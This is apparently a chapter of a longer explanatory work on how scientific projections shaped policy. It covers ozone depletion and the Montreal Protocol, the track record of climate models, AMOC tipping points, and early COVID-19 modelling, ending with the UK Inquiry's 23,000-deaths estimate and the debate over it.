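By 1974, scientists had measured CFCs in the air in amounts that roughly matched total industrial production to date, which suggested that nothing was removing them quickly. Molina and Rowland calculated that the gases would last 40 to 150 years and that, at constant emissions, concentrations would climb to 10 to 30 times their 1974 level. Nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone. They warned that a loss would keep growing for some time after its discovery, because gas already released would still be rising into the stratosphere. They also noted that their calculation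 covered only reactions between gases and that chemists knew almost nothing about how chlorine reacts on the surfaces of particles in the stratosphere, a gap that later proved to be the important one.

### What governments knew at each step

| Step | Measured | Modelled | Attributed to CFCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aerosol ban, 1978 | CFCs and chlorine compounds in the stratosphere, no ozone loss | Eventual global loss of about 7%, range 2–20% | Nothing yet |
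| Vienna Convention, March 1985 | No clear global loss | Eventual global loss of 2–4% | Nothing yet |
| Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | Deep spring loss over Antarctica | Gradual global loss if CFC use kept growing | Antarctic loss suspected, cause disputed |
| London amendment, June 1990 | Antarctic loss together with high chlorine monoxide, small losses in the north | Chlorine still rising under the 1987 limits | Antarctic loss, with wide agreement |

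The US government banned CFCs in nearly all spray cans in 1978, when scientists had only partly confirmed how CFCs would destroy ozone and nobody had observed any loss. The ban cost little because other propellants and pump sprays were already on the market. The US National Academy of Sciences had estimated in 1976 that about 7% of ozone would be lost. As laboratories remeasured the reaction rates, the estimate rose to 16.5% in 1979, then fell to 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1984. The danger therefore appeared to be shrinking by the time of the Vienna Convention in March 1985, which accordingly committed its members to research and cooperation but set no limit on any substance.

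Two months later, *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin, 1985) reported measurements from Halley, a British research station. By 1984, the spring ozone layer over Halley was only about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades, according to UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*. The models had projected only small changes for at least another decade. Farman and colleagues pointed out that those models described a single column of air at 30° north, and that people had accepted the results by default as global estimates.

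A NASA satellite had been recording the same losses, but its processing software flagged very low readings as suspect, and the team was still checking them when the British paper appeared. The satellite data then showed that the October minimum over Antarctica had fallen by 40% between 1979 and 1985. Detection was delayed partly because such low values were assumed to be errors.

### An error in the dangerous direction

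The models missed the hole because they left out reactions that happen on the surfaces of cloud particles. In the polar winter, the stratosphere gets cold enough for thin clouds to form. Most stratospheric chlorine is normally held in two compounds that do not harm ozone, but on the cloud particles these compounds react with each other and release chlorine in a form that spring sunlight splits into atoms. Solomon, Garcia and colleagues proposed this explanation in 1986 in *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone*.

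Solomon (1999) compared the theory with observations. At an altitude of about 40 kilometres, where reactions between gases dominate, around 10% of the ozone had been lost, as predicted. Over Antarctica, about half of the total ozone column was disappearing each September. The models were therefore accurate about the reactions they included, as the calculation was in the Idaho accident. No ordinary safety margin would have covered the difference between a global loss of a few per cent and a local loss of half. Researchers discovered the error because staff at Halley had been measuring ozone since the 1950s, before anyone suspected CFCs.

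When governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, scientists were still arguing over whether chlorine, changes in the winds, or nitrogen oxides produced by solar activity had caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Research flights from Chile were then showing that ozone fell sharply where chlorine monoxide rose, but the team didn't announce its results until two weeks after the signing. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, later wrote that the hole had given the negotiators no clear signal because nobody could yet explain it. By his account, the treaty rested on the older projections of gradual global loss.

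The ozone hole probably still hastened the treaty by alarming the public. UKRI cites an estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that a later discovery would have delayed the treaty by five to ten years. This counterfactual is hard to test, but it is consistent with the quick ratification that brought the treaty into force in January 1989.

### A treaty that members could tighten

The 1987 protocol was too weak to protect the ozone layer. It required industrial countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it by 1998. But CFCs stay in the atmosphere for many decades, so chlorine would have kept accumulating even at half the emissions.

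The Montreal Protocol requires its members to review the limits at least every four years in light of new scientific, technical and economic information. A two-thirds majority can tighten the schedule for a listed substance, and the change binds every member without further ratification. Adding a substance requires a formal amendment. The members agreed in London in 1990 to end CFC production by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 industrial countries moved their deadline up to 1996. A fund set up in London helps developing countries pay for compliance.

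Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues estimated what the treaty achieved by simulating a world in which production of these gases had kept growing by 3% a year. In their 2009 study, two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065. *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* (Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara) reports that under the treaty the ozone hole has begun to heal, although unexpected new emissions of several banned gases are undermining the recovery. Measurements had shown that one of these gases, CFC-11, was declining more slowly than expected. Researchers traced much of the excess to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

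Chlorine builds up over years and declines slowly once emissions stop, so the parties to the Montreal Protocol could start with a weak limit and tighten it in London three years later. A process that doubles every few days leaves no time to negotiate such a correction.

### From Charney to the precaution clause

The first widely accepted projection of global warming came from a panel that the meteorologist Jule Charney led for the US National Academy of Sciences in 1979. It estimated climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if carbon dioxide in the air doubles, at 1.5 to 4.5°C, with a most likely value near 3°C. The range came mostly from two groups of computer models. One of the modellers, Syukuro Manabe, later told the journal *Science* that his own model gave about 2°C and a rival one 4°C, and that Charney added half a degree at each end as a reasonable margin of error. That margin was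 a convention, like the 0.05 in criticality limits. The estimate has held up well, since in 2021 the IPCC gave a best estimate of 3°C and a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C.

The panel had clear measurements of rising CO₂ but had not measured any warming that it could attribute to the gas. It expected visible warming to lag behind the rise in CO₂ because the oceans absorb heat slowly. Verner Suomi wrote in the foreword that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late."

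In June 1988, James Hansen of NASA told a US Senate committee that he was 99% confident that the recent warming was not a chance fluctuation. His team projected warming under three emission scenarios and considered the middle one, Scenario B, the most plausible. Many of his colleagues thought he had spoken too soon. The first IPCC report, in 1990, projected warming of about 0.3°C per decade if emissions continued unchecked, but stated that the warming so far could still be natural variability and that unequivocal detection of the human effect was unlikely for a decade or more.

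Governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in 1992 on that basis. Article 3.3 says that members should take cost-effective precautionary measures, and that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty should not be used as a reason" for postponing them. The article uses the word "should" and sets no quantity, limit or date, so it does not specify how much a government must do in response to a given projection.

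### Scoring seventeen projections

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, checked how the early projections had turned out. They found 14 projections in 11 papers that gave both a future temperature path and the CO₂ assumptions behind it, and added the projections from the first three IPCC reports. They compared each projection with five temperature records, from its publication until 2017 or the end of the projection. They called a projection consistent with the observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between projected and observed warming included zero.

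Ten of the 17 passed. Four of the others had projected too much warming and three too little.

Comparing projected with observed warming mixes errors in a model's physics with wrong assumptions about what people would emit. Hausfather and colleagues separated the two by looking at warming per unit of radiative forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other human influences trap, measured in watts per square metre. They divided the change in temperature by the change in forcing and multiplied by 3.7, the forcing from doubled CO₂. In a hypothetical case, a model projects 0.3°C of warming per decade from forcing that grows by 0.6 watts per square metre, while the real world warms by 0.2°C from 0.4 watts. Both give 1.85°C per doubling of CO₂. The model's physics was right, and it projected 50% too much warming because it assumed too much forcing.

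After adjusting for differences between projected and actual forcing, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. Hansen's Scenario B overestimated the warming by about 54%, but its forcing also grew 27% faster than actual forcing, largely because of methane and halocarbons, the group of gases that includes CFCs. The Montreal Protocol probably accounts for part of the overestimate, since it cut emissions that Hansen's team had expected to continue. After the adjustment (1.54 divided by 1.27), the model is still about a fifth too sensitive, but that is within the uncertainty of the observations. In the first IPCC report, forcing grew 55% too fast. Adjusting for this lowers its projected warming from 0.3°C to 0.19°C per decade, close to the observed rate.

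The correction can also show that a projection was right by luck. A 1970 projection by the climatologist J. Murray Mitchell got the warming almost exactly right but failed the second test, because its accuracy came from two errors that cancelled. Like several early models, it ignored the time the oceans need to warm up, which made its response too strong, and it left out all gases except CO₂, which made its forcing too weak.

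The score of 14 out of 17 deserves some caution because the projections are not independent (Hansen's 1988 paper alone supplies three) and wide error bars make it easier to pass. The climate scientists' blog RealClimate (2019) adds that it is not obvious how to correct for forcing, because the real forcing is uncertain, mainly due to aerosols, the fine particles that reflect sunlight. The strongest evidence is the record of the 1970s models, whose makers projected warming when the world appeared to have been cooling for decades. The same check can be done in other fields, such as epidemics or AI, only if modellers write down their assumptions as quantities that somebody later measures.

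### Models that run hot and scenarios that run high

The accuracy of earlier climate models does not guarantee that newer ones are accurate. In 2020, Mark Zelinka and colleagues found that 10 of 27 new models had a sensitivity above 4.5°C, the top of Charney's range, mostly because of how they represented clouds. Several of these models also simulated faster warming over recent decades than was observed. In 2021, the IPCC therefore stopped using the plain average of all models as its best estimate and gave more weight to those that matched observed warming, much as criticality analysts correct for a code's bias.

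Scientists have argued at least as much about emissions. For years, many studies used the RCP8.5 scenario and called it "business as usual". Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected in 2020 that it assumed a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100, which had become very unlikely. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues replied that year that total emissions since 2005 were within 1% of the scenario, and that it remained useful for planning up to mid-century. Both claims can be true, because scenarios differ little in their first decades. But a study that uses RCP8.5 to describe the year 2100 presents an extreme case as a forecast.

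Since then, reality has moved further from that scenario. Solar and wind power have continuously outpaced even the most optimistic forecasts, while fossil fuels have grown more slowly than analysts predicted ten years ago, according to a UN Environment Programme (UNEP) summary reproduced in *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) on the blog Desdemona Despair. Human behaviour has been harder to project than the climate's response to it.

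### Knowledge without matching policy

UNEP compares what governments have promised with what their targets require. Its October 2026 report concludes that warming will pass 1.5°C, the lower limit in the 2015 Paris Agreement. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that emissions in 2025 were equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of CO₂, about the same as in 2024, and that their average growth has slowed from 1.7% a year before 2016 to 0.8% since.

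| Cut in emissions relative to 2025 | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Current pledges, if countries carry them out in full | 5–8% | 11–15% |
| Needed for the smallest overshoot of 1.5°C still possible | 18% | 45% |

Even on the second path, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C before declining. Current commitments would lead to 2.6°C of warming this century and current policies to 2.8°C, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026).

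These yearly comparisons can mislead because UNEP also revises its methods and benchmarks. Projected warming under pledges fell by 0.3°C between the 2024 and 2025 reports, but *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025), from the Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL, attributes 0.1°C of that drop to new methods. In the 2025 report, UNEP measured the 2035 emissions gap against a path in which cuts start in 2025 and the overshoot is larger. The gap is 16 billion tonnes, but it would have been 25 billion against the previous path. Most of the difference arises because the previous path assumed cuts from 2020 that never happened.

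In February 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, along with all greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. A legal fact sheet on EPA's *Final Rule* (2026) gives as reasons that the Clean Air Act does not authorise such standards and that they are futile because they cannot materially affect the global climate. Neither reason requires EPA to show that the projections were wrong. In September, EPA repealed most of the 2024 limits for power plants and proposed to repeal the rest. According to a further EPA fact sheet (2026), this step will save up to $310 billion.

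*GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* (Jones, 2026) reports an estimate by the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, that the power plant repeal could add 7.5 billion tonnes of CO₂ by 2047. At the IPCC's rate of roughly 0.45°C per thousand billion tonnes, this would warm the planet by about 0.003°C, which gives the argument from futility some support. But warming is the sum of many such contributions, and almost any single rule in any country would look futile by this measure. Challenges to both repeals were pending in court in November.

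The United States also left the Paris Agreement on 27 January 2026, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. The United Nations' notice *United States of America* (2026) gives 27 February 2027 as the date the country leaves the 1992 convention and is no longer bound by its Article 3.3.

### Why ozone policy moved faster

Governments acted more decisively on ozone than on climate because CFCs were much easier to replace than fossil fuels, not because the ozone projections were better. Projections of ozone loss had changed by a factor of about five within a few years, and the models then failed to predict the ozone hole, while climate models were roughly right from the start.

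A few chemical companies made nearly all CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, produced about a quarter of the world's supply. In 1986, DuPont said it could develop substitutes within about five years if regulation created a market for them. Once the company expected limits at home, it had reason to want the same limits for its foreign competitors. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so joining was the safer choice for a country that wanted to keep buying or selling the gases. By contrast, fossil fuels supply about four-fifths of the world's energy, and some countries' economies depend on selling them.

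Cost estimates also favored acting on ozone. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), cites an official calculation that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly from fewer deaths from skin cancer. The benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion even if no other country had joined. These figures depend heavily on how one values lives saved many decades later, but the ratio is so large that the conclusion would hold even if the estimates were far off. For the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997, Sunstein gives estimates of costs to the United States far above its benefits. A government facing that calculation needs much more confidence in the projections, or more concern for people elsewhere and later, before it acts. Solar panels and batteries have since become far cheaper, which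 makes the climate case more like the ozone case than it was in 1997.

### Tipping points

Most climate damage grows with total emissions, without a sharp threshold, but some parts of the climate system have tipping points. Once warming pushes one of these parts far enough, a feedback can sustain the change, and the full effect may take decades or centuries to appear.

The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) is the best-known example. It carries warm, salty water north, where the water cools, becomes denser, sinks and flows back south at depth. Salt helps the water sink, so if rain and melting ice dilute the northern Atlantic, less water sinks and the current weakens. The weaker current brings less salt, which makes the water fresher still. The circulation recovers from such a disturbance below the threshold, but above it each round of weakening leads to a larger one until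 the circulation collapses. A collapse would cool north-western Europe by several degrees and shift the tropical rains.

Researchers try to detect an approaching tipping point through critical slowing down, in which a stable system recovers from disturbances more slowly as it nears the threshold. In the simplest model, a fraction *a* of each disturbance remains after one time step, *a*² after two, and so on, while new random disturbances keep arriving. If each disturbance has a variance of 1, the system's variance is 1/(1 − *a*²).

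| Share left after one step (*a*) | Share left after ten steps | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 5.3 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 10 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 50 |

The system therefore fluctuates more, and each value is closer to the one before it. The arithmetic is nearly the same as for subcritical multiplication, where weather corresponds to the stray neutrons and *a* to k. An observer who sees both the fluctuations and the resemblance increase could in principle extend the trend to *a* = 1 and estimate the date, as Fermi extended his line to the critical layer.

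In 2023, Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen, a climate physicist and a statistician at the University of Copenhagen, looked for signs that the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) was approaching a tipping point. Continuous direct measurements of the current at 26° north began only in 2004, so they used sea surface temperatures south of Greenland from 1870 to 2020 as a stand-in and subtracted the effect of global warming. Both warning signs they checked, variance and autocorrelation, had increased. They then fitted a model in which the system moves steadily towards a threshold, and estimated that it would tip around 2057, with a 95% confidence range from 2025 to 2095.

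That range assumes that the model and the data are right. In a 2024 paper in *Science Advances*, Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues varied the patch of ocean that stands in for the AMOC, the assumptions about how the system approaches its threshold, and the method of filling gaps in old ship measurements, which are sparse for the 19th century. The estimated date of collapse ranged from 2050 to 8065. They concluded that the uncertainties are too large to date a collapse from historical records.

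This objection is convincing. Fermi's team counted neutrons from the pile itself, controlled each step and knew that a critical size existed. The Ditlevsens had an indirect record of a single run that nobody controls, and their method assumes a threshold ahead. More variable weather, or a change in how ships measured temperature, could produce the same signs even if there were no threshold.

Studies using physical models have not settled whether the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) will collapse. The IPCC judged in 2021, with medium confidence, that it will not collapse abruptly before 2100. In 2024, René van Westen and colleagues made it collapse in a complex climate model by slowly adding fresh water, and found signs that the real circulation is moving toward collapse. In 2025, Jonathan Baker and colleagues reported that a weakened AMOC survived extreme warming in all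 34 models they examined, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept pulling deep water to the surface.

Not knowing when the AMOC would tip is no evidence that the threshold is far away, and Ben-Yami's range of dates includes the middle of this century. The Paris Agreement's temperature limits serve partly as a safety margin, but nobody has measured how far 1.5°C or 2°C is from the AMOC's tipping point.

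## Early COVID-19 decisions and estimates of what delay cost

Ministers facing COVID-19 in early 2020 had much less time to correct a weak first step than the ozone negotiators, who had years. In some countries infections doubled every three or four days, while the figures ministers saw reflected infections from one to three weeks earlier. Modellers tried to account for this delay at the time, and have since tried to estimate how many deaths an earlier decision would have prevented. The second task is harder because nobody can observe the outcome of a decision that no government took.

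### What officials could see

One of the first estimates of the outbreak's true size came from counting infected travellers. By mid-January 2020, Chinese authorities had confirmed 41 cases in Wuhan, and doctors in Thailand and Japan had found three more in travellers from the city. About 3,300 people a day flew abroad from Wuhan's airport, which served some 19 million people. A team at Imperial College London assumed that each infected person could be detected for about ten days, so each had about a 1 in 575 chance of being detected abroad. Three cases abroad therefore implied about 1,700 in Wuhan, with a range of roughly 400 to 4,500.

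At the end of January, Chinese researchers who had studied Wuhan's first 425 patients estimated that R was about 2.2 and the doubling time about a week. R was clearly above 1, but the doubling time was much less certain. British advisers used a doubling time of five or six days in mid-March, and by 23 March they estimated that the number of intensive care patients was doubling every three to four days.

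British laboratories could not correct the estimate because, for most of February, they mainly tested people who had travelled to an affected region or met a known patient. They could therefore detect few infections that had spread within the country. On 12 March, with 590 confirmed cases, the government stopped testing people with mild symptoms and reserved tests for hospitals. Its scientific advisory group, SAGE, thought the true number was 5,000 to 10,000. The next day, SAGE noted that its modellers were receiving data five to seven days late and that the country might be further into the epidemic than they had thought. The attempt to contain the virus had failed by then, but according to the BBC's health editor Hugh Pym, the official inquiry found that the experts had not advised a change because they didn't know how widely the virus was spreading.

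### Working back from deaths

Deaths are a late signal, but they are less likely to go unrecorded than mild infections. The method is the same as for the Ebola estimates of 2026. By 16 March, the UK had recorded 55 deaths and 1,543 confirmed cases. If the disease kills 0.9% of the people it infects, those deaths correspond to about 6,100 infections some 20 days earlier, the average time from infection to death. Adding the growth since then gives:

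infections today = (deaths ÷ fatality ratio) × 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

| Doubling time | Growth in 20 days | Infections by 16 March |
|---|---|---|
| 6.3 days | 9-fold | 55,000 |
| 5 days | 16-fold | 98,000 |
| 4 days | 32-fold | 196,000 |
| 3 days | 102-fold | 620,000 |

On 17 March, Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, told MPs that 55,000 infections was a reasonable rough figure. The figure came from a rule of thumb of 1,000 infections per death, which fits a fatality ratio of 0.9% only if infections double about every six days.

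The formula assumes that every death occurs exactly 20 days after infection. In a growing epidemic, people who die unusually quickly make up a larger share of the deaths so far. Allowing for this lowers every figure in the table, especially the last. The fatality ratio was also uncertain. Nobody could have made a precise estimate from 55 deaths, but even the lowest row is 35 times the confirmed count.

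### Report 9

Also on 16 March, Imperial College published *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), the projection that many people associate with Britain's change of policy. *Report 9* adapted a simulation previously used to plan for pandemic influenza. The simulation uses census data to place simulated residents in households, schools and workplaces. Infection then spreads between them at random, with about a third of transmission at home, a third at school or work and a third elsewhere.

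The team set R at 2.4, based on early growth in Wuhan, and also tried values from 2.0 to 2.6. They used a generation time of 6.5 days, which with an R of 2.4 gives a doubling time of just over five days. They assumed that 4.4% of infected people would need hospital treatment, that 30% of those would need critical care and that half of the critical care patients would die. Including deaths outside critical care, the fatality ratio was 0.9%, with a range of 0.4% to 1.4%.

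Ferguson and colleagues projected that if nobody did anything, 81% of the population would catch the virus and 510,000 people would die in Great Britain, along with 2.2 million in the United States. Multiplying a British population of 65 million by the 81% infection rate and a 0.9% fatality rate gives about 475,000 deaths, which is most of the British figure. The projection left out the extra deaths that would follow once hospitals ran out of beds. Ferguson and colleagues called the scenario unlikely because people would change their behaviour without being told to. Critics who treat the projection as a failed forecast ignore its main condition, which was that nobody would do anything.

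The practical question was whether slowing the epidemic would be enough. Under the best policy of that kind, people with symptoms would isolate, their households would quarantine and the over-70s would keep their distance from others. The team projected that this would halve the deaths, to about 250,000, but that demand for beds would still be at least eight times what hospitals could supply. Previous plans had assumed half as much demand for critical care, and the team corrected this only a few days before publication, after seeing patients in Italy and the UK. Ferguson and colleagues therefore recommended suppression, which means bringing R below 1 and keeping it there. For an R of 2.4 without measures, they projected:

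| Policy in Great Britain | Deaths over two years | Peak critical care beds (capacity about 5,000) |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 510,000 | 180,000 |
| Case isolation, household quarantine, distancing by everyone | 85,000–98,000 | 9,700–11,000 |
| Case isolation, distancing by everyone, closed schools and universities | 12,000–53,000 | 1,200–5,700 |
| All four measures | 8,700–39,000 | 1,200–4,900 |

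The lower death figures, and the lower bed figures in the last two rows, apply if distancing starts whenever critical care units diagnose 60 new cases in a week. The higher figures apply if the government waits for 400. Under the policy in the second row, the trigger makes little difference to the peak. The drawback was that distancing would be in force for roughly three-quarters of the time until a vaccine arrived. The team also warned that hospitals would see no effect for two to three weeks after measures began, so a government that waited for full wards would have acted too late.

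Later data support some of these inputs better than others. *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021) estimated that the initial fatality ratio in England was 1.0%, close to the assumed 0.9%, but that R was 2.8, higher than any value tried in Report 9. It also estimated 48,600 deaths in England by 1 July 2020, more than the highest two-year total that Report 9 projected with all four measures in place. The epidemic had probably gone further by late March than the simulation assumed. The simulation also did not model care homes separately, and about 28% of the deaths occurred there. Both sets of estimates come from Imperial College and share several authors, including Neil Ferguson, so they are not independent.

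The effects of the measures were assumptions too. Ferguson and colleagues assumed that "distancing by everyone" would cut contacts outside home, school and work by 75%, which no government had tried to do for months. They said they could not tell how populations would respond, and they did not consider economic or ethical questions.

### When governments acted

Some governments had acted weeks earlier. The table gives the date of a decisive step in each place, although the steps were of very different kinds.

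| Place | Step | Confirmed cases then | Cases per million | Deaths then | Deaths per million by 1 July 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Epidemic command centre opens, 20 January | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| South Korea | Highest alert level, 23 February | about 600 | 12 | about 5 | 5 |
| San Francisco Bay Area, six counties | Order to stay at home, 17 March | under 300 | about 40 | a few | under 100 |
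| New Zealand | National lockdown, 25 March | 205 | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| UK | Advice to avoid contact, 16 March | 1,543 | 23 | 55 | – |
| UK | Order to stay at home, 23 March | 6,650 | 99 | 335 | over 600 |

Confirmed cases are a poor guide to how early a government acted. On 16 March, the UK had fewer cases per million people than New Zealand had when it locked down nine days later, but the UK had 55 deaths and New Zealand had none. Applying the method above to those 55 deaths gives an estimate of tens or hundreds of thousands of UK infections. The Bay Area's case count is also a poor guide, because testing in Santa Clara County remained limited until the end of April, according to *The impact of long-term non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 epidemic dynamics and control*, a modelling study of the county.

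Taiwan and South Korea never ordered their whole populations to stay at home in 2020. Taiwan began checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December, before it had any cases, and later relied on border controls, quarantine and contact tracing. South Korea approved its first commercial test on 4 February and could test thousands of people a day when a large cluster appeared in Daegu two weeks later. Tracing works while cases are few enough to follow up one by one, so acting early made milder measures possible.

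These places had other advantages. Taiwan had dealt with SARS in 2003 and South Korea with MERS, another coronavirus disease, in 2015, and both had changed their laws and laboratories afterwards. New Zealand is remote and found its first case only on 28 February. Geneticists later found that travellers had brought the virus into the UK more than a thousand times, mostly from elsewhere in Europe. A comparison of five places can't separate the effect of timing from these differences.

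### What one week was worth

Counterfactual models try to isolate the effect of timing by changing only the date of action within the same country. In May 2020, Sen Pei, Sasikumar Kandula and Jeffrey Shaman of Columbia University published an estimate of this kind for the United States. They modelled all 3,142 counties, linked by data on commuting and other travel, and adjusted the model day by day to reproduce the cases and deaths reported up to 3 May. This gave them a transmission rate for each day. They then reran the model with the rates from 15 March onwards shifted one or two weeks earlier.

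In the model, starting interventions one week earlier prevented about 35,300 deaths by 3 May, a reduction of 54%. Starting two weeks earlier prevented 58,300, or 89%. More than half of the deaths prevented by starting one week earlier were in the New York area. The Johns Hopkins Novel Coronavirus Research Compendium's *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States* objects that the model lumps all interventions together and that its results apply mainly to dense metropolitan areas. The first objection matters more, because a governor choosing between closing bars and ordering people to stay at home can't use the model to determine which would work.

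The same model illustrates how detection lag misleads governments when they lift restrictions. When Pei and his colleagues simulated relaxing the restrictions on 4 May and letting R rise to 1.5, reported cases kept falling for almost two weeks although infections were already growing. Waiting three weeks instead of two to restore the restrictions led to about 32,000 more simulated deaths by 1 July.

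Knock and colleagues ran a similar analysis for England with a more detailed model, which followed people by age through infection, hospital wards and intensive care, and included care homes. It used data on deaths, hospital admissions, bed occupancy, swab tests and antibody surveys from each of seven regions. In the model, locking down a week earlier reduced first-wave deaths from 48,600 to 25,600 (95% range 15,900 to 38,400), and locking down a week later raised them to 132,800. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, a simpler study of England up to 1 June, used confirmed cases and estimated that measures one week earlier would have led to about 34,000 fewer deaths.

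Much of this variation comes down to one number. *Joint Analysis of the Epidemic Evolution and Human Mobility*, a study of Spain's first wave, points out that if R is constant at first, the effect of moving an entire response depends only on the initial doubling time. Moving it forward by one doubling time halves infections and deaths. One can therefore turn each result around and ask which doubling time would produce it:

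| Estimate for acting one week earlier | Reduction | Doubling time that would produce it |
|---|---|---|
| New York area, deaths (Pei and colleagues) | 86% | 2.5 days |
| England, cases (*Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*) | 74% | 3.6 days |
| United States, deaths (Pei and colleagues) | 54% | 6.2 days |
| England, deaths (Knock and colleagues) | 47% | 7.6 days |

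The first two are close to the growth that hospitals in New York and England saw in March. The national American figure averages over places where the virus spread at very different speeds. The estimate by Knock and colleagues, from the most detailed of the four models, is surprisingly low for a country where the number of intensive care patients doubled every three to four days. Care homes may be part of the reason, because infections there kept rising in the model after the lockdown began. On this evidence, halving the deaths looks like a cautious estimate of the effect of acting a week earlier, provided that the whole response could have been brought forward.

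That condition is the weak point. The models assume that people would have changed their behaviour just as much a week earlier, when they had seen fewer deaths on the news. They also count deaths only up to a fixed date, so a death that an earlier lockdown postponed until the autumn counts as prevented. Knock and colleagues warn that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the autumn measures also came earlier. The 95% ranges don't account for either problem, because they reflect uncertainty about the values used in the model and assume its structure is correct.

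Climate scientists could check Hansen's projections against measurements, but no one can measure what would have happened if England had locked down on 16 March. A counterfactual model can calculate what an earlier response would have achieved if it had worked as the real one did. Whether it would have done so is a judgement about how people would have behaved, and could not be resolved with more epidemic data from the same spring.

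### Where the 23,000 came from

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, published its findings on political decisions in November 2025. BBC's *Lockdown could have been avoided* reports that the inquiry found the threat should have been clear by the end of January 2020 and called February "a lost month". According to The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report*, the Cabinet did not meet during that month's school holiday, and Prime Minister Boris Johnson chaired no meetings of the government's emergency committee.

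The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* says that the mandatory lockdown in March should have started a week earlier, and that this would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July. It also says, without giving a figure, that the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary if the advice of 16 March on isolation, household quarantine and distancing had come sooner, when there were fewer cases.

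The figure of 23,000 is the difference between the 48,600 and 25,600 deaths in the study by Knock and colleagues. The executive summary of the Inquiry's report said that modelling "has established" the reduction. *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) reports that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two long-standing critics of lockdowns, objected that the Inquiry was presenting speculative modelling as settled fact.

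The official regulator, the Office for Statistics Regulation, partly agreed. In a letter of 19 February 2026, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, it called the wording overconfident. It also found a more basic problem with the executive summary, which gave 23,000 as the effect of moving the mandatory lockdown from 23 to 16 March. Ferguson, who had given the Inquiry the modelling evidence, confirmed to the regulator that the model had also brought the voluntary measures of 16 March forward by a week. The paper had not spelled this out.

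In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah, the Inquiry's secretary, accepted that "established" was too definitive and pointed out that the main report says "estimated" and "could have". But he said the regulator's second point "does not change the position", because the finding on timing rests on all the evidence the Inquiry heard.

He is right that the case for acting earlier does not depend on one model. But the second point changes what the number means. The number applies to a scenario in which the government advises people to keep apart on 9 March and orders them to stay at home on 16 March. The Inquiry's executive summary described a scenario with the 16 March order but without the advice a week earlier. That would probably have saved fewer lives, and how many fewer depends on how much the voluntary measures achieved on their own.

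### Whether infections fell before the lockdown

Simon Wood, a statistician at the University of Edinburgh, has argued that the steps taken before the lockdown achieved a great deal. Deaths in English hospitals peaked on 8 April, only 16 days after the lockdown began, although death follows infection by about three weeks on average. Because the delay varies widely between patients, Wood did not simply count back three weeks. He searched for the curve of daily infections that, combined with the full spread of delays, best reproduced the daily deaths. In a paper in the journal *Biometrics*, he concluded that fatal infections were already falling before the lockdown.

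Knock and colleagues had concluded that only national lockdowns consistently brought R below 1. Their model lets the transmission rate change direction only on the dates of major policy changes. Wood and Ernst Wit, a statistician in Lugano, rebuilt the model with a smooth curve for that rate and corrected what they considered errors in two of its time delays. In their version, R probably fell below 1 some days before the lockdown. They saw no sound basis for using the original model to estimate deaths under different lockdown dates.

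The criticism of the fixed dates is sound, because if a model lets transmission change only on policy dates, its estimates will tend to attribute any change to the policies. A smooth curve has the opposite problem, since it can spread a sudden drop over the days before it, though Wood and Wit checked for this and found that it did not explain their result. The two sides disagree about what happened within roughly one week, and the death data they both use cannot show the timing of infections that precisely. A weekly swab survey of randomly chosen people would have answered the question, but England did not start one until late April.

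Even if Wood is right that voluntary measures turned the epidemic around, introducing them earlier would have prevented many deaths, and the scenario behind the 23,000 estimate included that shift. His result would also support the Inquiry's claim that earlier advice might have made a lockdown unnecessary, though that claim is hard to reconcile with the finding by Knock and colleagues that milder measures left R above 1. Wood's result would undermine the Inquiry's conclusion that without the lockdown of 23 March, growing transmission would have caused an unacceptable loss of life.

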